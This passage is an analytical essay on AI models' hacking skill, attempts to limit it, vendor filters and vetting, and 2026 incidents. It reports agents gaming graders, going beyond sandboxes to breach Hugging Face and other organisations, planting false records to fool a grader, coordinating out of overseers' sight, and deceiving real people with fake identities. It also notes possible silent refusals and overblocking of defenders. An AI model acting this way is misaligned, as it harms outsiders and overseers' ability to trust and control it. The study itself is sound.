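AISI also tested an early version of Opus 5 on its private simulated networks, and Anthropic reprints its findings. Opus 5 took over "The Last Ones" from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be luck. On "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences such as anti-virus software on every machine, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.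 AISI concluded that the three were about equally good at attacking small, weakly protected networks once inside.

These results are the best evidence that a general model can learn to operate in a network without practising attacks, since Anthropic neither built the networks nor ran the attempts. AISI fills its networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker needs patience and a good memory for what it has found, but seldom needs to invent a difficult exploit. That may be why Opus 5 keeps up with Mythos 5 here and falls behind in Firefox. Opus 5 also fell behind on CyScenarioBench, where the defences respond, while those in AISI's networks only record the alarms.

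### What Mythos 5 has that Opus 5 lacks

The general-improvement account has trouble with the last column of the table. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are nearly level on coding, and nearly level at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 is well ahead at exploiting them. The Firefox test shows where the gap opens, because it gives half marks to a model that gains control of the processor's registers (the small slots that hold the values a computer is working on) without completing the attack. Here are the three models' 250 attempts each, with the share of promising attempts that each one finished:

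| Model | Attempts with at least register control | Working exploits | Share finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

All three models usually get a foothold, and Mythos 5 almost always succeeds from there. The eight-step calculation would put Mythos 5 at about 98% per step, compared with 92% for Opus 5. A difference in general reliability should also show in long programming tasks, where small mistakes add up too, but the two models score about the same on ProgramBench. In that test, a model gets a compiled program and its manual, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Opus 5 scored 83% after one session and 93% after five, and Mythos 5 scored 84% and 93%. ProgramBench is especially useful here because Anthropic reported it for Mythos 5 itself, rather than for Fable 5, whose safeguards can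 lower its scores. They did so on FrontierBench, a set of hard command-line tasks, where they intervened in 26% of Anthropic's trials.

So at least two things make a model good at exploits. One improved along with coding between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Mythos 5 has more of the other than Opus 5 does, although those two models program about equally well.

Security exercises are the obvious candidate for the second. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, thinks Opus 5 falls short on attacks partly because Anthropic left out the relevant training. Anthropic has not said that Mythos 5 practised attacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the training as a mixture of public, private and model-written data followed by substantial post-training, and does not mention security tasks there or in the chapter on security. When Anthropic announced Opus 5, the only earlier model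 it named as also having had this training left out was Opus 4.8. This suggests that Mythos 5 did get the training, since it would be odd to point out the omission for the Opus models if the Mythos models had never had it either. But this is weak evidence, because companies don't word their announcements for such close reading.

The other possible explanation is model size. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 5, which suggests that Fable 5 is bigger, though prices depend on other things too. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns), design and training methods as undisclosed, and *Behold Mythos!* does the same for Mythos 5. A bigger model generally remembers more obscure detail from pretraining. Exploit development requires a lot of this detail, such as how a particular browser arranges its memory. A test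 like SWE-bench Pro requires much less because the model can read the project's code.

Biology offers a rough check on these candidate explanations. Anthropic says Opus 5 also trails Mythos 5 in biological research, mostly on long projects that the model runs by itself. If Anthropic withheld only security training, the biology gap suggests that Mythos 5 has a more general advantage in specialist fields. But thezvi thinks Anthropic also avoided the relevant training in biology. If so, the two gaps have the same cause, and the biology gap doesn't help distinguish between the explanations.

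Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic's cheaper line, also shows that models with similar general scores can differ greatly in hacking skill. It scored 17% on Anthropic's run of FrontierBench, just behind Opus 4.8 at 18.7%. On CyScenarioBench it completed 3.3% of the attacks, while Opus 4.8 completed 24.4%. Security training probably doesn't explain the gap, since Opus 4.8 reportedly had none. Some general difference that FrontierBench doesn't capture, perhaps size, probably matters for long attacks.

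Anthropic reports that a later release, Claude Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's security tests, including the four on which Mythos 5 was already ahead at exploitation. Like the comparison with Mythos 5, this one is between two product lines that may differ in both size and training. Isolating the effect of security training would require two copies of one model with the same pretraining and coding practice, and security exercises for only one of them. Anthropic may have run such an experiment but has not published one.

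### What Opus 5 may have learned anyway

Pretraining includes a lot of writing about security, so the Opus 5 results show only that a model can develop hacking skill without practising attacks. They don't show how well a model would hack if it had learned programming but never read about hacking.

Anthropic says Opus 5's training data included text generated by AI models, but doesn't say which ones. If a model that is good at exploits wrote solutions to programming problems for a newer model to learn from, the newer model could pick up some of its way of working, even if nobody asked the older model about security. This is only a possibility, but it applies to nearly every recent model, and it weakens a developer's claim that it did not train a model to hack.

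The boundary between programming exercises and security exercises is also blurred. Suppose a model is rewarded for repairing a program that crashes on a malformed image file. It has to find which line writes outside its allocated memory and which input makes that happen. Until it writes the repair, it does the same work as a person looking for vulnerabilities. A company trying to avoid security training might well keep this exercise, because every programmer has to fix crashes. ProgramBench is also close to the boundary. It requires a model to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source, which is part of a security specialist's job, although the model can only run the program and is not allowed to use the usual tools for taking it apart.

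This would explain the results. Ordinary debugging gives a lot of practice at causing and understanding crashes, and Opus 5 equals Mythos 5 at those tasks. Debugging gives no practice at turning a crash into control of the machine, because an engineer stops once the bug is gone, and Opus 5 lags behind at that task. If this is right, training a model to code also trains it to find vulnerabilities, but does not teach it much of what exploit development requires.

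However, the near-tie in discovery may be partly an effect of the test. Three quite different models, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5, crashed 77% to 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. Such similar scores may mean that the test is nearly saturated, although every target has a known crashing input, so a score of 100% should be possible in principle.

This evidence depends on Anthropic's own statements about training, which vary in wording. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not *explicitly* train Mythos Preview for these skills. The system card for Opus 5 says the company did not *deliberately* train it on security tasks, and the launch announcement says the company *intentionally avoided* doing so. Only the last statement describes a precaution. The other two would be true even if the model had learned some hacking by accident, for instance by breaking out of badly built coding exercises,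 as commenters speculated about Mythos. Anthropic made its statement about Opus 4.8 only when that model's successor came out, and the security chapter of Opus 4.8's own system card doesn't mention it.

Anthropic sells coding models, so it benefits if people believe that hacking skill is an unavoidable by-product of good programming. It also benefits from a reputation for caution. But its claim about Opus 5 is not very flattering, because it amounts to saying that a precaution failed to keep the model's hacking skill from rising sharply, and many employees would know if the claim were false. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic gave Opus 5 no exercises in attacking systems, but harder to be confident that none of its coding exercises amounted to practice in attacking them.

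### Adding security training

Researchers have also taken models that could already program and trained them on attacks. The 2025 project CTF-Dojo built 658 capture-the-flag puzzles that a program can run and mark, then trained open models on 486 successful attempts. That is a tiny amount of training data by the field's standards, yet scores on three hacking benchmarks rose by up to 11.6 percentage points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 31.9% of the benchmark tasks.

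A sister project, Cyber-Zero, trained models without running any targets. It had language models read the accounts that people publish after solving such puzzles and write out the keyboard session that might have led to each solution. Models trained on these invented sessions gained up to 13.1 points. The gains could not have come from learning about particular systems, since there were none. The models seem to have learned how an attack usually proceeds and relied on their existing programming skill for the rest. This fits the sceptics' idea that models have a good deal of unused ability, which a little practice of the right kind brings out.

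But practice did not make up for a weaker model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, its researchers tested how dangerous someone could make it by training it to hack as well as they could, using capture-the-flag tasks in a coding environment. It was still a worse hacker than o3, a more capable OpenAI model that the company did not consider highly dangerous in security. If security exercises were the main source of hacking skill, gpt-oss ought to have come out ahead.

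Among the most capable models, GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest case of deliberate security training. OpenAI described it in February 2026 as the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. Lyptus found it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, so the training evidently didn't put it well ahead of every other model. The training may still have raised its score, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much security practice Opus 4.6 had.

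The sceptics' prediction that openly available models could soon match Mythos Preview will be easier to check. GLM-5.2 is already not far behind the leading models on short security tasks. But if an open model did match Mythos Preview, we would learn little about where the skill comes from unless its makers published what they trained it on.

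## Can hacking skill be reduced or blocked while coding skill is kept?

Claude Opus 5 became very good at hacking even though Anthropic says it gave the model no exercises in attacking systems. A company that wants a model to code well but hack poorly therefore has to do more than leave out those exercises. It can reduce the model's knowledge of attacks or its ability to carry them out, or it can restrict what people may do with the model. Anthropic tried both approaches in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7.

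### A better programmer that hacked no better

When Anthropic released the model, it said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security skills, meaning to lower them while leaving its other skills alone. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement what it had tried or whether it worked.

Opus 4.7 is most naturally compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives the coding scores, and thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, collected most of the security scores from Anthropic's testing report. The ExploitGym results come from Wang and colleagues. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw in a real program and has to produce an input that triggers it.

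| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | 96% | 96% |
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 74% | 73% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Firefox: partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| ExploitGym: exploits of the assigned flaw | 15 | 7 |
| ExploitGym: hidden string by any route | 36 | 9 |

Coding improved, with the odds of success on SWE-bench Pro rising 1.6-fold, nearly as much as between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The odds of a working Firefox exploit rose 11-fold in that later step, but here the number of working exploits went from about two in 250 attempts to three. CyberGym scores hardly changed, and Cybench was too easy to show a difference.

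The exception is partial success in Firefox, usually register control without a finished exploit, which doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, but that is still well above Opus 4.6's score. So Opus 4.7 got further into an attack more often, which is odd because Anthropic had tried to reduce its hacking skill.

### Did Opus 4.7 lose skill or stop early?

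Opus 4.7 did clearly worse only on ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues tested it with Anthropic's filters off, so blocked requests can't explain the drop. Chance might explain part of the drop, since two equally good models would differ by as much as 15 to 7 more than one time in ten, but it can't plausibly explain the gap between 36 hidden strings and 9.

Judging by the logs, Opus 4.7 behaved differently from Opus 4.6. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, against 67 for Opus 4.6, and made 54 model calls per task, against 286. Both models needed about 102 calls per task on the tasks they solved, but Opus 4.7 gave up much sooner on the ones it didn't solve. Wang and colleagues found that it often judged the flaw impossible to exploit and stopped. Sometimes it must have been right, because perhaps a third of ExploitGym's flaws can't lead to arbitrary code execution.

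Training may have made the model worse at seeing how to use a flaw, or it may have taught the model to give up on this kind of work, which would look the same from outside. Switching off a company's filters doesn't undo refusals that a model learned in training, and Wang and colleagues counted 36 open refusals by GPT-5.4 and 23 by GLM-5.1. They report no such count for Opus 4.7. But a model that says "this flaw can't be exploited" may be mistaken, or it may be refusing without saying so.

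A third possible explanation, unrelated to security, is that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models, as Anthropic says it does. ExploitGym assigns one flaw per task, but Opus 4.6 got most of its hidden strings through other flaws it found along the way. A model that follows instructions more literally would get fewer strings that way. This is consistent with seven of Opus 4.7's nine hidden strings coming from the assigned flaw, but it doesn't explain why the number obtained through assigned flaws fell from 15 to 7.

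Prompts to keep going in ExploitBench raised Opus 4.7's average from 3.46 to 3.66 of the 16 capabilities. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't just stopping too soon, because the prompts should have raised its score more if giving up early had been hiding a lot of skill. But a model that has dismissed a flaw as useless may not return to it when told to keep trying.

A better check would be to train a copy of Opus 4.7 briefly on security tasks. If its scores rose quickly, the earlier training had only hidden the skill, whereas a slow rise would mean the model had lost something it had to relearn. Outsiders can't run this experiment because only Anthropic has the model's parameters.

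Hacking skill stayed roughly flat in Opus 4.7 while coding improved, but it rose on most tests in the next release. Opus 4.8 produced working Firefox exploits in 22 of 250 attempts and rose to 78.8% on CyberGym, though it did no better than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test. Its coding score rose to 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a smaller gain than the previous release made. The simplest reading is that Anthropic's attempt to limit hacking skill had a modest effect and wasn't carried over to Opus 4.8. But exploit scores tend to jump once a model becomes reliable enough at each step, so Opus 4.7 may simply have fallen short of that point.

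### Removing knowledge from a model

A more direct method, called unlearning, trains a finished model to lose what it knows about a topic. The best-known results come from 2024 work on WMDP, a collection of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks. Training pushed a model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a meaningless random pattern, while keeping its activity on ordinary text as it was.

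An open model with seven billion parameters fell from 44% to 28% on the hacking questions, where guessing would score 25%, and lost about one point on a broad test of general knowledge. It kept most of its general computer science knowledge but lost much of its knowledge of computer security, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Other researchers then recovered most of the lost knowledge with a little further training, so the method had hidden the knowledge more than erased it.

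These results are weak evidence about today's coding agents, because the model was a poor hacker to begin with and the test measured factual knowledge. Finding the OpenBSD flaw took patience more than special knowledge, and a company can't make a model less patient without making it worse at debugging.

The alternative is to remove text on the topic from the training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere did this for dangerous biology. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, far more than models that had gone through unlearning, with no measurable loss of other abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them.

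That weakness would matter more for hacking. A coding agent reads files, manuals and often web pages as it works, so it can look up a technique that its training left out. A filter for hacking would also be harder to define than one for biology. A company can drop papers on making viruses more infectious and keep the rest of the subject, but security fixes are scattered through the history of almost every large program. OpenBSD's two-part repair is ordinary code from which a reader can learn to check that a list isn't empty. A model trained without such repairs would be worse at hacking, but it would also write less secure programs.

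Filtering might work better on specialised hacking knowledge that most programmers rarely need, such as how a browser lays out its memory and how attackers get round particular defences. Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at writing exploits but not at programming, which suggests that this knowledge is partly separable from coding skill. A company might widen that gap by removing knowledge about exploits. The model would probably still be able to find vulnerabilities, because that depends on reading code well.

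### Why the same request can serve both sides

Restricting use means deciding which requests to refuse, and the text of a request often isn't enough to decide that. Suppose someone pastes in the code that shows invoices at the online shop and asks for a script proving that one customer can read another's. The shop's programmer might want the script to convince her manager that the problem is serious and to check the repair afterwards, but a thief could send the same request and use the same script to copy the invoices.

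Anthropic calls such requests dual use, and says that legitimate ones are distinguished by who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A filter has access only to the conversation and can't verify either, so it has to rely on how often similar requests come from attackers and how much harm they could do. Anthropic sorted security work into four categories on that basis for Claude Fable 5.

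| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malicious software, hiding from anti-virus programs, copying out stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, moving between machines, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
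| Low-risk dual use | Surveying public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Let many requests through, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, responding to a break-in, taking malicious software apart to study it | Block none of it, apart from false alarms |

Nearly all of a programmer's work is in the bottom row, and most of network operation is in the top two. Vulnerability discovery is the difficult case because it appears in two rows, depending on how hard the flaw is to find. The categories also depend more on purpose than on technique. Taking malicious software apart counts as benign, while looking for flaws in somebody's compiled program does not, though both require a model to understand a program without its source code.

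The filters work in two stages. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags and determines whether to block the conversation. This reduces computation because only a small share of traffic needs the slower, more thorough check.

Even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare. In a made-up example, 100 of every 100,000 security-related requests come from attackers, and a filter catches 95 of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 999 legitimate requests and 95 harmful ones, so more than 90% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of harmless-looking requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made the band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but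 turns away more honest users.

### Where Opus 5's line falls

Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, with one change. Anthropic lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because finding bugs is a normal part of writing software. Anthropic still blocks using it to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, generate exploits or do penetration testing. It reasons that someone with the source code is usually responsible for it, while an attacker often has only the compiled version.

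The rule works well for private software such as the shop's website, because outsiders can't get the code. It works less well for open-source programs such as OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux. Anybody can download their source code, as Mythos Preview's testers did, and an attacker can have Opus 5 search it as freely as a maintainer can. The rule also inconveniences some defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check a program it bought but doesn't have the source code.

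Allowing discovery and blocking exploitation makes more sense given what Opus 5 can do. It is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so the rule gives everyone its strongest security skill. The blocks apply to turning a flaw into a working attack, where Opus 5 is weaker anyway. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the restriction on Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with filters. Those filters are supposed to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. On Anthropic's own crash-finding test, Fable 5 would have almost no lead over Opus 5, which anyone can use. Either Anthropic believes that Fable 5 finds harder flaws than that test measures, or the release of Opus 5 removed much of the reason for the restriction.

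Anthropic also had outside teams try to get past Opus 5's safeguards. One team spent about 100 hours on a set of example attacks and completed one, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on others. Another spent about 16 hours and completed none, and a third ran an automated attacker 150 times per task without success. These trials were short compared with what a determined criminal group could attempt, but they suggest that casual misuse is hard.

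### What blocking costs legitimate users

The command-line test FrontierBench gives a rough idea of how often safety filters interrupt harmless work. Anthropic's filters flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls, spread over 26% of its attempts, and handed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. They flagged 5% of Opus 5's calls, in 4% of its attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no filters. The 74 tasks lean towards science and engineering, such as physics simulation and machine design, and nobody was attempting a real attack, so the filters did not prevent any.

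Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flags concerned security. The filters also cover biology, and some of the tasks are in computational biology, so the 42% isn't an error rate for the security filter alone. The flags still probably lowered Fable 5's score, which was 33.7%, compared with 18.7% for Opus 4.8. If the flagged attempts did as well as Opus 4.8 does on average, Fable 5 must have scored about 39% on the others. The flags would then have lowered its score by about five points, and a customer paying for the stronger model might not know why it did worse.

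The safeguards hinder people who work in security more. With the default safeguards on, Opus 4.8's success rate on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw from its description, fell from 78.8% to 1.0%. Software maintainers do the same task when they receive a bug report, because they can't be sure a repair works without reproducing the flaw. Anthropic listed vulnerability detection among the uses it did not block for Opus 4.8, but reproducing a flaw was evidently too similar to the start of an exploit.

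Questions asked during incident response also read much like an attacker's. Someone investigating a break-in has to ask about the intruder's tools, the passwords they took and the machines they could have reached next. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, complained that models refused to help during a security incident. Anthropic classifies incident response as benign, so blocking it would be a mistake by its filters. That mistake does more harm when an attacker is already inside, because the defender can't wait for a correction.

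Anthropic says the filters on Opus 5 block far fewer defensive coding tasks than those on Fable 5 but catch almost as many harmful requests. It measured this on samples of real conversations, using a language model to judge which were defensive. Like the filters, that model can only infer a person's purpose from the text.

### Vetted access

Companies can avoid some of these errors by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 and invited security professionals to apply. For Opus 5, approval removes the blocks on finding and confirming flaws, including in bug bounty programs. Businesses can apply separately to have the blocks on penetration testing removed. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Wang and colleagues relied on both programs to run ExploitGym.

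Approval makes a very large difference. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary filters on. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools. In the rest, it took a few surveying steps but made no progress towards an exploit. With the filters off, the same model had exploited 120 of the assigned flaws.

OpenAI set tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. It reserved the model's full security abilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced security requests. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and kept the whole model from the public. If the filters are good enough, OpenAI's approach lets ordinary programmers benefit from a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to release.

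Vetting means checking who users are instead of guessing what they intend, which is easier to verify but slower. Large companies with security departments can wait for approval, but volunteers who maintain small open-source libraries may never apply, even though they most need help if attackers get similar models. Approval also covers everything a user does afterwards, so the AI company has to keep monitoring approved accounts in case someone else starts using one.

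### The skill stays in the model

Blocking hacking requests does not reduce the skill of the model behind the filter. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 scored higher on CyberGym than Opus 4.7, 78.8% against 73.1%. With safeguards on, it scored lower, 1.0% against 7.1%, purely because Anthropic had improved the filter. A test run through a company's public service can therefore show how safe the service is, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do if somebody removed the filter, stole the model or ran it unfiltered inside the company. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network with OpenAI's safeguards off, and the public version is the same model with safeguards on.

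Filters of this kind also depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machine, without any filter or vetting unless they choose to add it. The developer can still train the model to refuse, as GLM-5.1's 23 refusals show, but anyone who has the parameters can train it further. Restricting use is therefore hardly an option for these models, and any protection has to come from changing the model itself, the approach with the weakest evidence.

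Open models also affect what other companies choose to block. Anthropic says it blocks the hardest kinds of vulnerability discovery because attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw that month would have given attackers help no other tool could, but finding it today wouldn't help them because every scanner already looks for it. By the same reasoning, once a free model can find a given kind of flaw, blocking other models from finding it mainly hinders defenders. AISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the leading models on short security tasks, so a restriction on such tasks may be useful for only a few months.

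## What have AI agents done with this skill outside the limits they were set?

AI companies and government testers often run models without the filters and vetting that limit what customers can do with them. In 2026, agents running in these conditions broke into other people's computers without being asked to. Most were taking a hacking test and went beyond it, which is mainly a problem for the few organisations that run such tests. Others were doing ordinary work, such as filling in a spreadsheet, and turned to hacking when they got stuck. That could be a problem for any company that uses agents.

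| Case | Task | Was hacking part of the task? | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exploiting assigned flaws | Yes | Credentials, private data, source code and control of some servers |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacking a simulated network | Yes | Very little, because people spotted the malicious code |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Security tests | Yes | Access to three organisations |
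| OpenAI's training runs, from May 2026 | Spreadsheets, programming, finding files | No | Internet access, a stranger's credentials, control of practice machines |
| Alibaba's ROME, reported December 2025 | Training in coding and tool use | No | Computing power for mining cryptocurrency |
| Irregular's simulated company, 2026 | Research, writing and backups | No | Passwords and extra privileges |

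### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which requires using a known flaw to retrieve a hidden string. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers. It had also left out the standing instructions and the supervising model that its coding agent normally has. It intended each agent to work alone on a sealed-off machine with no internet access.

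Some of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are probably impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents with a hopeless task looked for another way to pass, and were more likely to do so the longer OpenAI let them work. They found they could leave messages for each other in the internal service that supplied their software packages, and they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

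Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

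The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its hidden strings, so they could have submitted the right one for any task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that a grader would fail any agent that hadn't used its assigned flaw to get the string. They set out to learn how this grader worked and how to fool it. They thought Hugging Face, which also hosts datasets, might have the grader's code or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got the strings, so they would have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

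Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. It found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or earlier attempts, and 66 in getting shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. That last interest is closer to collecting resources than to looking up an answer. The researchers didn't have time to check the sorting in detail.

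On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials, which let a program act as a particular user, exposed in a public dataset. It posted them on the message board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their own credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. By the afternoon, one of them could run commands on Hugging Face's live systems. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

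The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took four private collections of source code, some internal data, and credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They also copied private files belonging to CyberGym, the test of triggering known flaws. They used many of the credentials to get further into Hugging Face's systems, and searched what they found for clues about the grader. One lead agent hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be running the programs the agents had to attack in ExploitGym, so that it could swap in easier ones. The agents it sent to look found no connection.

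They also used the accounts and machines of people who had nothing to do with the test. They found credentials in a public archive of pasted text for an account with a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account for four days to store stolen credentials, data and attack code. They broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and sent requests through it when OpenAI's network blocked direct access. Modal's own platform remained secure, but the agents gained computing power that nobody had given them and used it to relay data and continue the attack.

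Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, an alarm led OpenAI to agents that were taking over part of its own research network, where they read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. The next day, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents.

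Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the breach. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced unusual network activity to ExploitGym agents and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, the staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. The staff rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

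The agents' written reasoning suggests that they considered what they did to be cheating, although Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they may not have. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues often found such remarks in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. Doubts rarely stopped an agent from taking part, though at least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others.

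The evidence that the break-in happened as described is very good. OpenAI found two credentials in its agents' storage that Hugging Face had already cancelled, and both companies had come across the same Organization 1 account. The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker. Most of the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to read them. They warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so it may have made the agents look better than they were. Agents had also planted false records of commands in about 7% of the transcripts to test ways of fooling the grader.

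### Hacking tests that reached outsiders

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents at AISI acted outside the limits of a hacking test. They did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks, and in 10 of those runs agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, most of them part of a single effort by one agent.

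That agent, running Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and one suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the attempt nearly succeeded.

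The new element in this case was an elaborate deception of real people. CPO Magazine considers the agent's own decision to use deception new, but agents had already tried to deceive an automated grader during the Hugging Face attack. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that the people were real, because it may have thought at times that they were part of the simulation.

Nine of the ten runs were among Mythos 5's 43 (about one in five), and the other was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks so that the agent wrongly concluded it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed, so misconfigured tasks can't be the whole explanation.

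Anthropic disclosed in July that its models, too, had breached three organizations during its own security tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and the earliest breach was in April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in the public library from which Python programmers install code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

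AISI has since measured this kind of behaviour in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports how often models attacked software that others depend on, without being asked to and outside their task. With OpenAI's filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these figures count only completed attacks, they don't show whether the newer model is more inclined to go out of bounds or better at finishing the attacks it starts.

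The evidence is strong that agents given a hacking task will sometimes attack systems outside it. Three organisations have reported this from their own tests, and Hugging Face had its own record of the attack. It is much harder to say how often the same models would do this in normal use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ordinary users of its products get. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. OpenAI ran these tests itself and calls some of them preliminary, but a drop that large suggests the testing conditions contributed a lot to the behaviour.

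### Ordinary work that turned into hacking

The clearest cases of agents that turned to hacking during ordinary work come from OpenAI's training. On 8 May 2026, an agent needed files on Google Drive that it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet, though OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to break into the package service to get onto the internet, but failed. On 12 May, another agent couldn't open a protein database file it needed, and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, an agent that needed the same file searched for it on Hugging Face with a credential that a user had accidentally exposed.

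Other agents succeeded. One had to recreate a software library by feeding inputs to a hidden original and comparing the results, much as in ProgramBench. It found a flaw in the exercise that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and got full marks. Another had to save a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gained full control of the machine it was working on and changed its clock. Training rewarded the agent for succeeding, which made it more likely to try something similar again.

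Forum commenters had suspected something similar of Mythos. OpenAI found in its review that agents probed their surroundings more often as one training run went on. The review doesn't establish how much better the models became at hacking as a result. An agent that breaks out of an exercise must already have some skill, and the reward may mostly have taught it when to use that skill. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training runs, so this evidence rests on OpenAI's own account, though that account is easier to believe because it is specific and unflattering.

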